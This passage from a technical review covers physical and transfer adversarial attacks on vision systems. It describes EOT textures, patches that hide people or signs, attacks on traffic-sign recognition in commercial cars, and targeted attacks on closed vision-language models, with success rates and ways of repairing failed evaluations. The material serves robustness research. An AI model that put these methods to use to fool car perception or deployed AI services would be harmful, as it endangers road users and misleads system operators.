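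Lu and colleagues concluded that a car could ignore occasional errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames. This works only if the attack fails in most frames. With 11 independent frames, an attack that succeeds in 25% of them changes the majority vote about 3% of the time, while one that succeeds in 60% changes it about 75% of the time. Successive frames show nearly the same view, so errors tend to occur in runs, and a vote over a short period gives less protection than these figures suggest.

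The distances were also short. An A4 sheet is about 0.21 m wide, so photographing it from 1.5 m is like viewing a 0.6 m stop sign from a little over 4 m, and a car has to recognise a stop sign from much farther away.

The bigger limitation was that none of the attacks accounted for the camera's position. Lu and colleagues recognised this and asked whether someone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions.

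### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that it was possible, at least against a classifier. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), searches for a perturbation that works on average over many random views. Let t be a random transformation, such as a rotation followed by a change in lighting, and let T be the distribution it comes from. The attacker looks for the altered object x′ that maximises

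E over t from T of [ log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ]

The first term rewards a high probability for the target class. The second penalises visible changes, measured in LAB, a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive. A larger λ makes the perturbation less visible but usually less effective.

Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so each step of the attack uses a random sample:

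1. Draw a batch of random transformations.
2. Apply each one to the current version of the object.
3. Compute the gradient for each resulting image with respect to the object's colours.
4. Average the gradients and take a step.

Suppose brightening one spot on the object raises the objective by 4 units per unit of brightness when seen from the left, but lowers it by 4 when seen from the right. An attack computed only on the left view would brighten the spot, while EOT would leave it alone. If another spot has gradients of +3 and −1, the average is +1 and EOT brightens it. The averaging also discourages fine detail, because a pattern that disappears in most views contributes little to the average gradient. (The same method defeats defences that randomly transform each input.)

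For a solid object, the attacker changes the texture, the coloured surface wrapped around the shape. For a fixed position, every pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views with random rotations, backgrounds and lighting. For the printed objects, they also simulated camera noise and printing errors, because colours varied from one 3D print to the next.

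They 3D-printed a turtle with a texture meant to make it look like a rifle to the classifier, and a baseball meant to look like an espresso. They then walked around each object and took 100 photographs:

| Object | Target class | Other wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The attack failed to produce the target label in 18 photographs of the turtle and 41 of the baseball, but the classifier identified the object correctly in only 2 of those turtle photographs and 10 of those baseball photographs. Many of the wrong labels in the rest were close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. The classifier identified unperturbed prints of both objects correctly in every photograph, so the viewpoints alone don't explain the errors.

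A larger test with simulated objects gave similar results. The team made 200 adversarial textures for ten 3D models and rendered each one from 100 random positions. The classifier chose the target class in 83.4% of the images on average and the correct class in 1.1%. The success rate had a standard deviation of 21.7 points across textures, so some worked from far fewer positions than others.

In these simulations, the viewpoint alone caused errors. The classifier recognised the unperturbed models in only 68.8% of the random views. A trial that counts every error on a perturbed object as a success will therefore overstate the attack's effect, unless the researchers also photograph the clean object from the same positions.

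Athalye and colleagues found that EOT generally needs a larger perturbation to cover a wider range of views, and some of their perturbations were clearly visible. EOT also doesn't guarantee that the attack will work from views outside the chosen range. Their simulations covered every rotation of the object but varied the camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. Lu and colleagues had varied the distance by a factor of 3, and a car that approaches a sign from 30 m to 5 m varies it by a factor of 6. The turtle shows that an attack can succeed from nearly every angle at a similar distance, but not whether it would keep succeeding as the camera approaches.

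### The dispute over stop signs

Evtimov and colleagues (2017) optimised patterns for road signs over a set of real photographs taken from different positions. The patterns fooled road-sign classifiers. Athalye and colleagues objected that the evidence came from a few data points on nonstandard classifiers, and that an attacker would need many photographs of each object.

In an October 2017 follow-up, Lu's group reported that the signs from Evtimov's team did not fool two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Evtimov's team had cropped each photograph to the sign and resized it before classifying it. Lu's group argued that this removed much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign in the whole scene, and the box it draws varies from frame to frame.

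The claim that standard detectors resisted such signs was soon overturned. By December, Lu's group had built physical objects that fooled both detectors, although the perturbations had to be large. In 2018, Chen and colleagues used EOT to make printed stop signs that fooled Faster R-CNN. These results are consistent with the original experiment, in which the attacker had ignored changes of view. They show that its failures were largely due to the attack, so those failures were weak evidence that detectors are safe.

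### Recent trials of fixed patches

Most later physical trials use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that covers part of an object. The attacker can change the colours inside the patch by any amount but doesn't change the rest of the scene. The attack is therefore limited by the patch's area rather than by an ℓ∞ budget such as 8/255. Distance is still a problem because the patch covers fewer pixels as the camera moves away.

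In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 30 printed patches designed to hide people from detectors. They took 540 frames with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 m, angles from −90° to 90°, and five light levels. They measured average precision, a score that is higher when a detector finds more of the people and gives fewer false alarms.

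Zheng and colleagues found that average precision rose from 60% to 85% with distance, so the patches became much less effective. They describe the range as 0 to 9 m, although the closest distance they list is 3 m. In contrast, Lu and colleagues found that YOLO detected unperturbed stop signs less often from farther away. Target size may explain the difference. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall spans about 190 pixels at 9 m, which is plenty for a detector, while a patch 0.3 m wide spans only about 33.

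The patches were most effective from the front. Between −30° and 30°, average precision with the tested defences was 30–50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks. The trial had 540 frames of 30 patches, or only 18 frames per patch, spread over all the distances, angles and light levels, so it supports the general trends better than it supports a figure for any one combination.

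Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, followed fixed patches across whole scenes. Their physical test had seven scenes, each with one target. Three of the targets were road signs, and the other four were household or office items such as a laptop and a binder. For each scene, they optimised a patch in one view, called the anchor view, to make a classifier choose a particular wrong class. They attached the printed patch to the object and took about 305 photographs per scene from other positions. The attack succeeded in 45.3% of the photographs overall:

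| Distance | Under 15° from head-on | 15–45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1–3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | – |

As expected, the patches worked less often at greater distances, with success falling from about 60% to 25% in nearly head-on views. The effect of angle varied with distance. Up close, success fell almost to zero beyond 45°, but at 1–3 m it was higher beyond 45° than head-on. Each group mixes photographs of several objects, so differences in how often each object appears may explain part of this variation.

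Real photographs cover only the camera positions that someone has tried, so Yuan and Zhang also built AdvScene, which simulates other views. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting to reconstruct a real scene from clean photographs as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs, then adds the patch to the object's surface and renders the result from any camera position. They compared AdvScene with a simpler method that warps a flat image of the patch and pastes it onto each view.

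For close, oblique views, the flat overlay predicted a success rate of 59.9%, while AdvScene predicted 0% and the printed patch had achieved 0.2%. An overlay can keep the pattern clear at an angle where a real patch would look squashed or be partly out of sight, so digital tests of this kind can greatly overestimate the success of a printed attack.

Yuan and Zhang report that AdvScene's overall success rate was within 0.7 points of the physical one, or 99.3% consistency. This figure overstates AdvScene's accuracy because overestimates and underestimates cancel in the total. Across the eight groups in the table, the average error was about 6 points for AdvScene and 19 for the overlay. Beyond 3 m, AdvScene overestimated success by 15–17 points. The researchers therefore focus on shorter distances when they interpret their simulations.

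They then simulated 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, rendering 2,457 views of each. They attacked three classifiers and two detectors. To allow for errors caused by the viewpoint alone, they subtracted the failure rate on clean views from the rate on patched views, except for attacks aimed at a particular class. If a detector misses 70% of the patched signs from some angle and 50% of the clean ones, the patch's measured effect is 20 percentage points.

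Attacks succeeded most often near the anchor view and less often as the camera moved away from it. Attacks meant to produce a particular wrong class lost their effect fastest, while those that only had to cause an error or hide an object worked over a wider range of views. Rolling the camera, which turns the image without shrinking the patch, made little difference. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at long distances and steep angles.

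In the driving scenes, the patch lost more of its effect when the camera moved one way from the anchor view than when it moved the other way. A car passes a roadside sign on one side only, so moving the camera in one direction could turn the patch toward it, while moving in the other could turn the patch away. The two detectors also stopped and resumed detecting the signs at different positions, so a patch that fools both in one photograph may fool only one of them a few metres farther along the road.

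### Attempts to make patches hold across views

Including a few more views when computing a patch may not be enough to make it work from other angles. In *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting* (2021), Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues photographed 18 people from seven angles and two distances, producing 252 photographs. They computed a patch to hide people from the detector YOLOv2 and pasted it onto the photographs, warping it to fit each angle. They optimised one version using only the front view, and another using the front view and a view 30° to one side. The table shows how many people the detector still found. Without a patch, it found everyone.

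| Camera position | Patch computed on the front view | Patch computed on both views |
|---|---|---|
| 85° to one side | 71% | 65% |
| 60° to the same side | 75% | 72% |
| 30° to the same side | 92% | 100% |
| Front | 39% | 28% |
| 30° to the other side | 93% | 96% |
| 60° to the other side | 93% | 82% |
| 85° to the other side | 83% | 83% |

Adding the second view made the patch more effective from the front but didn't help at the added angle, where the detector found everyone. Tarchoun and colleagues recommend including several views in training, but their trial only weakly supports this. The patch also seemed to work better at 85° to the side than at 30°. That may result from the pasting, since Yuan and Zhang found that flat overlays overestimate success in oblique views.

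The team's second test used footage from Wildtrack, in which seven cameras filmed the same pedestrians. They computed the patch for one camera and transferred it to the others, where its effect varied widely. It cut the share of people that YOLOv2 found from 44% to 7% in one view, but only from 23% to 21% in another. Even without a patch, the detector found fewer than half of the people in every view.

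EOT samples far more views than this. Yuan and Zhang tested which parts of it matter by computing patches with different versions of EOT and placing each one in the reconstructed scenes of everyday objects. Patches computed without EOT rarely worked away from the anchor view, which agrees with what Lu and colleagues found in 2017. Weak transformations helped a little and strong ones helped a lot, but even stronger ones brought no consistent further gain.

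Training with geometric transformations (rotation, scaling, cropping and changes of perspective) produced nearly all of the benefit. Patches trained only against blur, noise and compression, or only against a simulated camera, almost never succeeded. Penalties that kept the colours printable or the pattern smooth had little effect on the range of views from which a patch worked. A patch that prints accurately can therefore still fail when the camera moves if it was not trained for changes in position.

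In *AngleRoCL*, Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a different kind of patch work across viewing angles. A text-to-image model generates the patch from a prompt such as "a blue square stop sign". The patch is meant to make a detector report a stop sign where a person would not see a normal one, so the attack fails when the detector reports nothing.

They first tested 15 prompts, which left out various combinations of a stop sign's usual colour, pattern, shape and text. They generated 50 patches per prompt and digitally inserted each one at 180 angles. The detector's confidence was generally highest near the front and fell toward the sides, and only a few prompts worked well. Adding the phrase "detectable at multiple angles in all directions" to the prompts made the results worse.

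Their method instead learns an artificial word for the prompt. It generates a patch, warps the image to simulate other viewing angles, and checks the detector's confidence at each angle. If the confidence is below a threshold, the method adjusts the numbers that represent the word, leaving the image generator unchanged. The attacker can then add the learned word to other prompts without repeating the optimisation.

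Ji and colleagues tested the patches on five detectors and report average relative improvements of 59% in digital scenes and 82% in physical ones. A large relative gain can still leave a low success rate. For example, a rise from 10% to 18% is an 80% improvement, but the attack would still fail in most views. The physical result is more important than the digital one because the training relied on warped flat images, a kind of simulation that Yuan and Zhang found unreliable up close at steep angles.

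Bagley and colleagues addressed distance by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour into larger regions, called superpixels, and giving each region a single colour during optimisation. Their method recomputes the groups at every step and passes gradients through the grouping, so the edges of the regions can move as the attack improves. Like the uniform blocks on the 0.6 m sign, the resulting coarse pattern loses less when a camera averages it. Fewer, larger regions should survive at greater distances, but they leave the attacker fewer patterns to choose from.

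Bagley and colleagues tested their patches on person detectors by showing them on a screen in front of life-size cardboard figures. This kept the pose and position the same for every patch, which is hard to do with people wearing printed shirts. They report that their patches outperformed earlier designs in both digital and physical tests. However, a screen emits its own light and needs no printer, so the test leaves out the colour errors that could weaken a printed patch.

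## Tests on commercial systems

In most of the physical trials, the researchers had a copy of the model they were attacking and could compute its gradients. Someone who buys a car or pays for a cloud service doesn't get the model's parameters, and usually doesn't get a description of how it processes an image. Most attacks on products are therefore transfer attacks, which are computed on a public model, called a surrogate, and then used against the product.

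### Traffic signs in four cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, describes tests of three published attacks on the sign recognition of four commercial cars. Such attacks either hide a real sign or make the car report one that isn't there. The researchers counted each combination of car, recognition function and attack separately, for a total of 30.

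Of these, 28 failed. The two that worked did so reliably, both on one car, labelled C2. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks, which had generally tested them on research models.

The success rate was zero on three of the four cars and, if the combinations were spread evenly across cars, about a quarter on C2. With only four cars and three attacks, the study can't give a dependable estimate for other cars, but it shows that success on research models was a poor guide to success on these products.

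The 28 failures don't show that a perturbation designed for one of these cars would also fail. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving, even though the researchers had only black-box access. The evidence comes from a single car and the researchers' own account.

### How remembering a sign changes the count

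The four-car study suggests that memory is a major reason for the failures. Many commercial systems store a sign once they detect it and keep it until the car has passed, even if the camera loses sight of it. An attack meant to hide the sign therefore has to work throughout the car's approach.

Suppose a car records 20 frames on its way to a stop sign, and an attack hides the sign in 90% of them. That leaves two frames in which the system can register the sign. If one frame is enough, the attack has failed, although its success rate per frame is 90%. (The same attack would easily defeat the majority vote over recent frames that Lu and colleagues proposed.)

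The rate per frame doesn't determine the rate per approach. Over ten approaches there are 200 frames, and an attack that hides the sign in 180 of them could have either of these results:

| Where the 20 visible frames fall | Success per frame | Success per approach |
|---|---|---|
| Two in every approach | 90% | 0 of 10 |
| All in one approach | 90% | 9 of 10 |

If frames were independent, an attack that works in 90% of them would have a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of hiding the sign for a whole 20-frame approach. It would need to work in 96.6% of frames to hide the sign on half of all approaches. Real frames aren't independent, so the true figure for the 90% attack would probably be higher than 12%.

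It also matters how much evidence the system wants before it stores a sign. A cautious designer might require several detections in a row, to avoid storing false ones. For the same attack with independent frames, the chances are:

| Detections in a row needed to store the sign | Chance that the sign stays hidden for 20 frames |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 98% |

A system that remembers signs can still be easy to attack if it is slow to store them. Also, if the system registers a stop sign only in the last frame, the car may not have time to brake.

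Memory has the opposite effect on an attack that tries to create a false sign. If the system has an independent 10% chance of detecting the false sign in each of the 20 frames, and one detection is enough, it stores the sign on 88% of approaches. An attack that tries to hide a real sign would clearly fail with the same success rate per frame.

Memory alone doesn't explain the results for individual cars. Every attack on C1 failed even though it has no such memory, and the only car on which any attack worked was C2, which does have it. The perturbations may not have transferred to C1's model, or may have lost their effect with distance and angle. Memory can turn a partly successful attack into a failure, but these tests don't show how many of the 28 failures it caused.

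### Image-recognition services

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger test on four cloud image-labelling services from Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba. The researchers combined different surrogates, training methods and attacks into 180 settings and perturbed 200 images under each, which produced 36,000 attacked images for object recognition and another 36,000 for gender classification.

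Scoring such a test is harder than scoring one on ImageNet because the services return several labels, each with a confidence score, from a vocabulary that doesn't match ImageNet's classes. For a clean photograph of a baseball, AWS gave "sports" 91.7%, "sphere" 86.7% and "baseball" 78.9%. If only the top label counted, this would be an error. Mao and colleagues listed by hand the labels they would accept for each of ten classes, and ignored any label below 50% confidence for Google and AWS or 10% for Baidu and Alibaba. They counted an image as misclassified if no acceptable label remained.

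They also recorded how often a service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate. This can happen without a misclassification, because the correct label may be in the list as well. The first two columns of figures are averages over the settings that used ResNet surrogates, and the last is from a separate experiment with random changes:

| Service | Misclassified | Surrogate's wrong label returned | Misclassified, random changes |
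|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The attacks failed on about 77–94% of the images despite a large ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, more than six times the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this budget left some visible noise. For gender classification, which Google's service doesn't offer, average error rates after the attack ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%, depending on the service and the person's gender.

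The misclassification rate apparently includes images that the service would have got wrong without an attack, so the perturbations may not have caused all the errors in the table. The rate can also miss some of their effect, because a service that loses the specific label still passes if it returns an accepted broad label such as "sports". Mao and colleagues warn readers not to rank the services by these figures, which depend on the ten classes, the hand-made lists and the thresholds.

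For the random changes, the team moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, and repeated this up to 1,000 times until the image fooled the surrogate. On average, the services misclassified more of these images than of the gradient-based ones. This is surprising because random signs achieved only a tenth of what chosen signs did in the linear example at the start.

Mao and colleagues conclude that a large ℓ2 norm helps a perturbation to transfer. Random-sign noise changes every pixel by the maximum allowed, while the minimum-norm Carlini–Wagner attack changes the image as little as it can. That fits the other results, in which the Carlini–Wagner attack transferred badly and FGSM caused a misclassification rate about 7 percentage points higher than PGD did. But heavy noise can also make an image harder for any model to recognise. Without a control using noise that wasn't selected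 for fooling the surrogate, we can't tell how many of these errors are due to transfer.

An average over many settings also gives the expected result for an attacker who picks a setting at random. In another test, with a different family of surrogates, adding the fitted effects of the best surrogate and the best attack gives a misclassification rate of about 45% on Google's service and 29% on AWS. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) also reports a high success rate for its own transfer attack against Google's service, counting similar classes as the same.

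An attacker can also learn from the service's answers. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced SimBA, the query-based attack mentioned earlier, and tested it on Google's service with 50 random images. The service didn't return probabilities for every label, so the researchers defined success as removing the original image's three highest-scoring labels. They report a high success rate within a limited number of queries. A service can therefore resist a transferred perturbation and still be vulnerable to an attacker who sends it many slightly different images.

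### Closed vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images in ordinary sentences. Early attacks on closed models, whose parameters are private, usually failed. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites a 2023 test by Dong and colleagues in which perturbed images changed Google Bard's descriptions 22% of the time.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, compared eight attacks, including their own, IAU-FOA. Each attack tried to make a model describe one image as if it were another, chosen in advance. They used 1,000 pairs of images and, for every attack but AdvDiffVLM, a budget of 16/255 in ℓ∞. In August 2026 they tested the three strongest attacks on five newer products. These are the average success rates:

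| Attack | Six open models | Six closed models | Five newer closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA | 0.2% | 0.1% | – |
| AnyAttack | 1.2% | 0.6% | – |
| AdvDiffVLM | 28.9% | 15.9% | – |
| M-Attack | 59.2% | 34.8% | – |
| FOA | 63.4% | 39.7% | – |
| M-Attack-v2 | 74.7% | 53.7% | 41.7% |
| MPCAttack | 78.5% | 58.9% | 45.2% |
| IAU-FOA | 86.3% | 75.0% | 66.7% |

Every attack did worse on the closed models than on the open ones, although it had no access to the parameters of either. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes this kind of drop to a larger gap between the surrogates and commercial models. The choice of attack made a much bigger difference than whether the model was open or closed.

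Three of the five newer products in the last column are versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's models were already harder to attack than the average, so the column may overstate how much more resistant newer products are. IAU-FOA succeeded on 55.7–61.4% of the pairs with the GPT-5.6 models, 75.6% with Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each count equally, its average success rate is 72%, only 3 points below its rate for the six older models.

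The attacks were targeted, so a failure doesn't mean the model described the image correctly. The researchers had each model describe both the attacked image and the target image in at most 25 words. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored how similar the two descriptions were, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The success rates therefore also depend on GPT-4o's judgement and the chosen threshold.

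Developers don't disclose everything that happens to an image before their model receives it. To see how much such processing might matter, Jia and colleagues applied six kinds themselves before sending the images to the six older closed models. Success rates for IAU-FOA, on 100 pairs of images, were:

| Processing before the model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% |
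| Fewer colour levels (4 bits) | 77.8% |
| Total-variation minimisation (smoothing) | 73.7% |
| ComDefend (a learned filter) | 61.8% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 60.5% |
| DISCO (a learned filter) | 58.7% |

JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate by only 5 points, while a simple median filter reduced it by 25. The attack still succeeded more than half the time in every case, and an attacker who knew about the filter could include it when computing the perturbation.

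The success rate with no added processing is 85.5% on the 100 pairs in this table, but it was 75.0% for the same attack and models on the full set of 1,000. The main reason is probably that the 100 pairs were easier, since M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack also did about 10 points better on them. Tuning to an unrepresentative sample may also have contributed, because Jia and colleagues chose some of IAU-FOA's settings using tests on 100 pairs with the closed models. Those tests also gave IAU-FOA some feedback from the products it was attacking, which a pure transfer attack would not have.

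M-Attack's results show how quickly such figures can become outdated. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), which introduced the attack, claims in its title a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In one of the paper's experiments, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-4o but under 20% on Claude 3.5. When Jia and colleagues tested it on later models, it succeeded less often on GPT-5.4 (21.9%) than on Claude Opus 4.8 (53.5%). They also used different surrogates and may have scored success differently, so the models' resistance may have changed less than these figures suggest. Even so, anyone who concluded from the Claude 3.5 result that Claude models resist the attack would have been wrong about Claude Opus 4.8.

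## Re-examined defences in which the attack was at fault

Many researchers have reported that attacks on their own defences failed, even though they could compute all of the model's gradients, only for the attacks to succeed once somebody repaired them. Gradient masking often causes these failures by hiding adversarial examples from attacks that follow the gradient. Designers can cause it unintentionally, as Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) point out in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*.

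### How gradients become useless

A model may contain an operation with no useful derivative. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) gives the example of a staircase function, which can round every pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. An ordinary 8-bit image passes through it unchanged. But the function is flat between jumps, so software that computes gradients returns zero for every pixel.

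Suppose this rounding function comes before the earlier linear classifier, whose score was 0.5. The gradient is then zero, so FGSM multiplies ε by zero and leaves the input unchanged. Moving every input by 16/255 against the sign of its weight still lowers the score to −0.13, as it did without the rounding.

Goodfellow used the staircase to criticise CLEVER, a method that samples gradients near an image to estimate how large a perturbation must be to succeed. If the sampled gradients are all zero, CLEVER rates the model as extremely robust. Certificates based on a Lipschitz constant avoid this problem only if the constant has been proved, because an estimate from samples can miss steep places, as an attack can.

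If a defence randomly rotates or rescales each image before classifying it, the gradient changes from one run to the next, and a step computed for one rotation may be useless for another. Averaging the gradient over many random draws, as in expectation over transformation (EOT), gives the attack a usable direction.

Gradients can also vanish because the loss is close to zero. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained a small CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way, with no defence, and attacked it with FGSM at 8/255. They then compared the images on which the attack succeeded with those on which it failed:

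| Average over the images | FGSM succeeded | FGSM failed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.0643 | 0.0011 |
| Length of the gradient | 2.07 | 0.03 |
| Gap between the two highest logits | 7.2 | 18.7 |

With one rival class and a margin of m, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). At a margin of 18.7 this is about 8 billionths, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient entries, so it can work with very small entries if their signs are accurate, but rounding errors at this scale can erase an entry or reverse its sign.

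The difference in gradients alone doesn't prove masking, because images with large margins may also be harder to attack. Lee and Chandrakasan found stronger evidence by attacking the surviving images again. They replaced the correct class in the loss with the second most likely one, which made the loss large again, and took a single step toward that class. Accuracy fell from 14.0% to 3.1% at the same budget, so FGSM had missed adversarial examples for about 11% of the images.

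Near-zero losses can also distort comparisons between ordinary networks. Under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1, a network 16 times as wide as another seemed 10.1 points more robust. After Lee and Chandrakasan corrected the attack, the difference was 0.4 points. This supports Sun and colleagues' earlier suspicion that the extra robustness of wide networks wasn't real. Removing most of a large network's weights seemed to lower its robust accuracy by more than 25 points, but the true drop was under one point. The original attack overstated the drop because gradient masking was stronger in the full network than in the reduced one.

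Common components such as ReLU have a milder version of the staircase problem. A ReLU unit with a negative input contributes nothing to the gradient, but the perturbation may switch it on. In the same small network, an FGSM step at 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU units on or off. Max-pooling units pass on only the largest of several values, and the step changed which input was largest in 20.6% of them. The gradient therefore described a somewhat different network from the one that classified the altered image. Using smooth approximations of these components to compute gradients usually changed the measured accuracy by only about one percentage point, but by 10 points for one network under FGSM.

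An attack can fail even when the gradient it follows is large and accurate. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) examined a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples at 16/255. The network correctly classified 71.0% of the test images when they were clean, 88.5% when they were attacked with FGSM at that budget, and none when they were attacked with PGD. Close to a typical image, the loss rose steeply in the direction of the gradient and then fell again, so a full FGSM step landed past the peak. The network had learned during training to make FGSM fail, which explains why Mądry and colleagues found no resistance to PGD in networks trained this way.

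### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

The term "gradient masking" dates from 2017, when Papernot and colleagues noticed that black-box attacks broke a defence that had resisted white-box ones. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They distinguished gradients that are missing or incorrect, gradients that depend on randomness, and gradients that are too small or large to use. By Talluri's count, they broke seven defences.

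The problem continued after Carlini and colleagues published their checklist the following year. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) recount in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that a 2020 study by Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry found overestimated robustness in 13 defences published after the checklist. That study used adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a specific defence after studying how it works.

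Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and researchers may disagree about whether an attack is adaptive. AutoAttack, which its developers used to re-evaluate published defences in 2020, doesn't require that judgement, but its four attacks can share a weakness that a new defence happens to exploit. Researchers therefore needed a way to recognise a faulty attack before anyone had found a better one.

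### Six indicators of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues defined six indicators, each of which detects one kind of attack failure. They paired each indicator with a remedy, though two of the remedies still depend on human ingenuity.

The test for unavailable gradients computes the gradient for an image and gives a warning if every entry is zero or the computation fails. The remedy is to leave the component that causes the problem in place for classification, but to use the derivative of a simple substitute when computing gradients. If the component changes its input only slightly, as the staircase does, the substitute can be a function that returns its input unchanged.

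An attack can fail when the loss changes erratically over tiny distances, because the slope at one point is then a poor guide to the slope at the next. One test for this draws 100 points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 from the image and warns if the loss differs from its original value by 10% or more on average. The average variation was 0.06% for an adversarially trained network and 41% for one of the defences with noisy gradients. An attack can smooth out the noise by averaging the loss over many random points or transformations.

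A silent success occurs when an attack finds an adversarial example but the program records a failure. For example, the attack may cross the decision boundary at step 30, drift back by step 50, and return the last image it reached. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries of the time, and seem to have been the first to describe it. The test checks whether any earlier point on the path fooled the classifier, and the remedy is to return the best point instead of the last one. A related problem is that AutoAttack returns the original image when it finds no adversarial example, which would make a transfer attack look weaker if someone reused its output on another model.

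**Incomplete optimisation.** This test tracks the best loss found so far and warns if at least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. If the loss improved by 4 over the whole run and by 0.2 over the last ten steps, those steps supplied 5% of the improvement and the search was probably still making progress. The remedy is to take more steps or larger ones. In an example from Lee and Chandrakasan, a network trained with an unusually strong penalty on large weights had a robust accuracy of 7.11% after five steps of PGD, against 0.12% for one without the penalty. After 100 steps, the first network was below 0.1% as well, so the penalty had only slowed the attack down.

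**Transfer failure.** Some researchers remove a difficult component of the defence, such as JPEG compression or a detector of suspicious inputs, attack the simplified model, and try the resulting perturbations on the complete one. This is in effect a transfer attack. The test flags the attack if a perturbation fools the simplified model but not the complete one. Repairing the attack requires including every component of the defence in the loss, and there is no automatic way to do that well.

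**Unreachable misclassification.** The last test removes the limit on the perturbation's size. An attacker could then replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck, so a misclassified input certainly exists. If the attack still fails, the search must have become stuck, perhaps in a flat region of the loss. A different loss function may help the search progress, but the evaluator has to find one that works.

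To save computation, the researchers check for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on ten images before running the full attack, since either fault would make the full attack pointless. Afterwards, they test for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack still fails, they try the unlimited budget on ten images.

### Seven defences under corrected attacks

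Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of seven published defences, ran Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy and DLR losses from AutoAttack, and finally ran an attack with the recommended corrections. Each figure is the robust accuracy on 100 images:

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
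| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with altered outputs | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Defensive distillation makes a network's softmax outputs extremely confident, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanishes. Attacking the logits directly is enough to restore the gradient.

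A k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, so a tiny change in the image can switch many of them on or off. The instability indicator gave warnings, as did the silent-success indicator, which flagged 23% of the images. The corrected attack averaged the loss over 2,000 noisy points, took more steps and returned the best result it found. Some warnings remained, so the true robust accuracy may be below 9%.

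The original attack on the ensemble, which combines several networks trained to differ from one another, took only ten steps. Increasing this to 100 steps reduced robust accuracy from 48% to zero. The convergence test compares the last ten steps with the whole run, so it was bound to give a warning for the ten-step attack.

Deep neural rejection adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. The original attack often got stuck in that class, and its steps were too small to make progress because they were proportional to the gradient. Using more steps and a loss that steers the attack away from the rejection class reduced robust accuracy from 75% to 3%. No one had shown this defence to be vulnerable before, and four of the researchers who did had helped design it.

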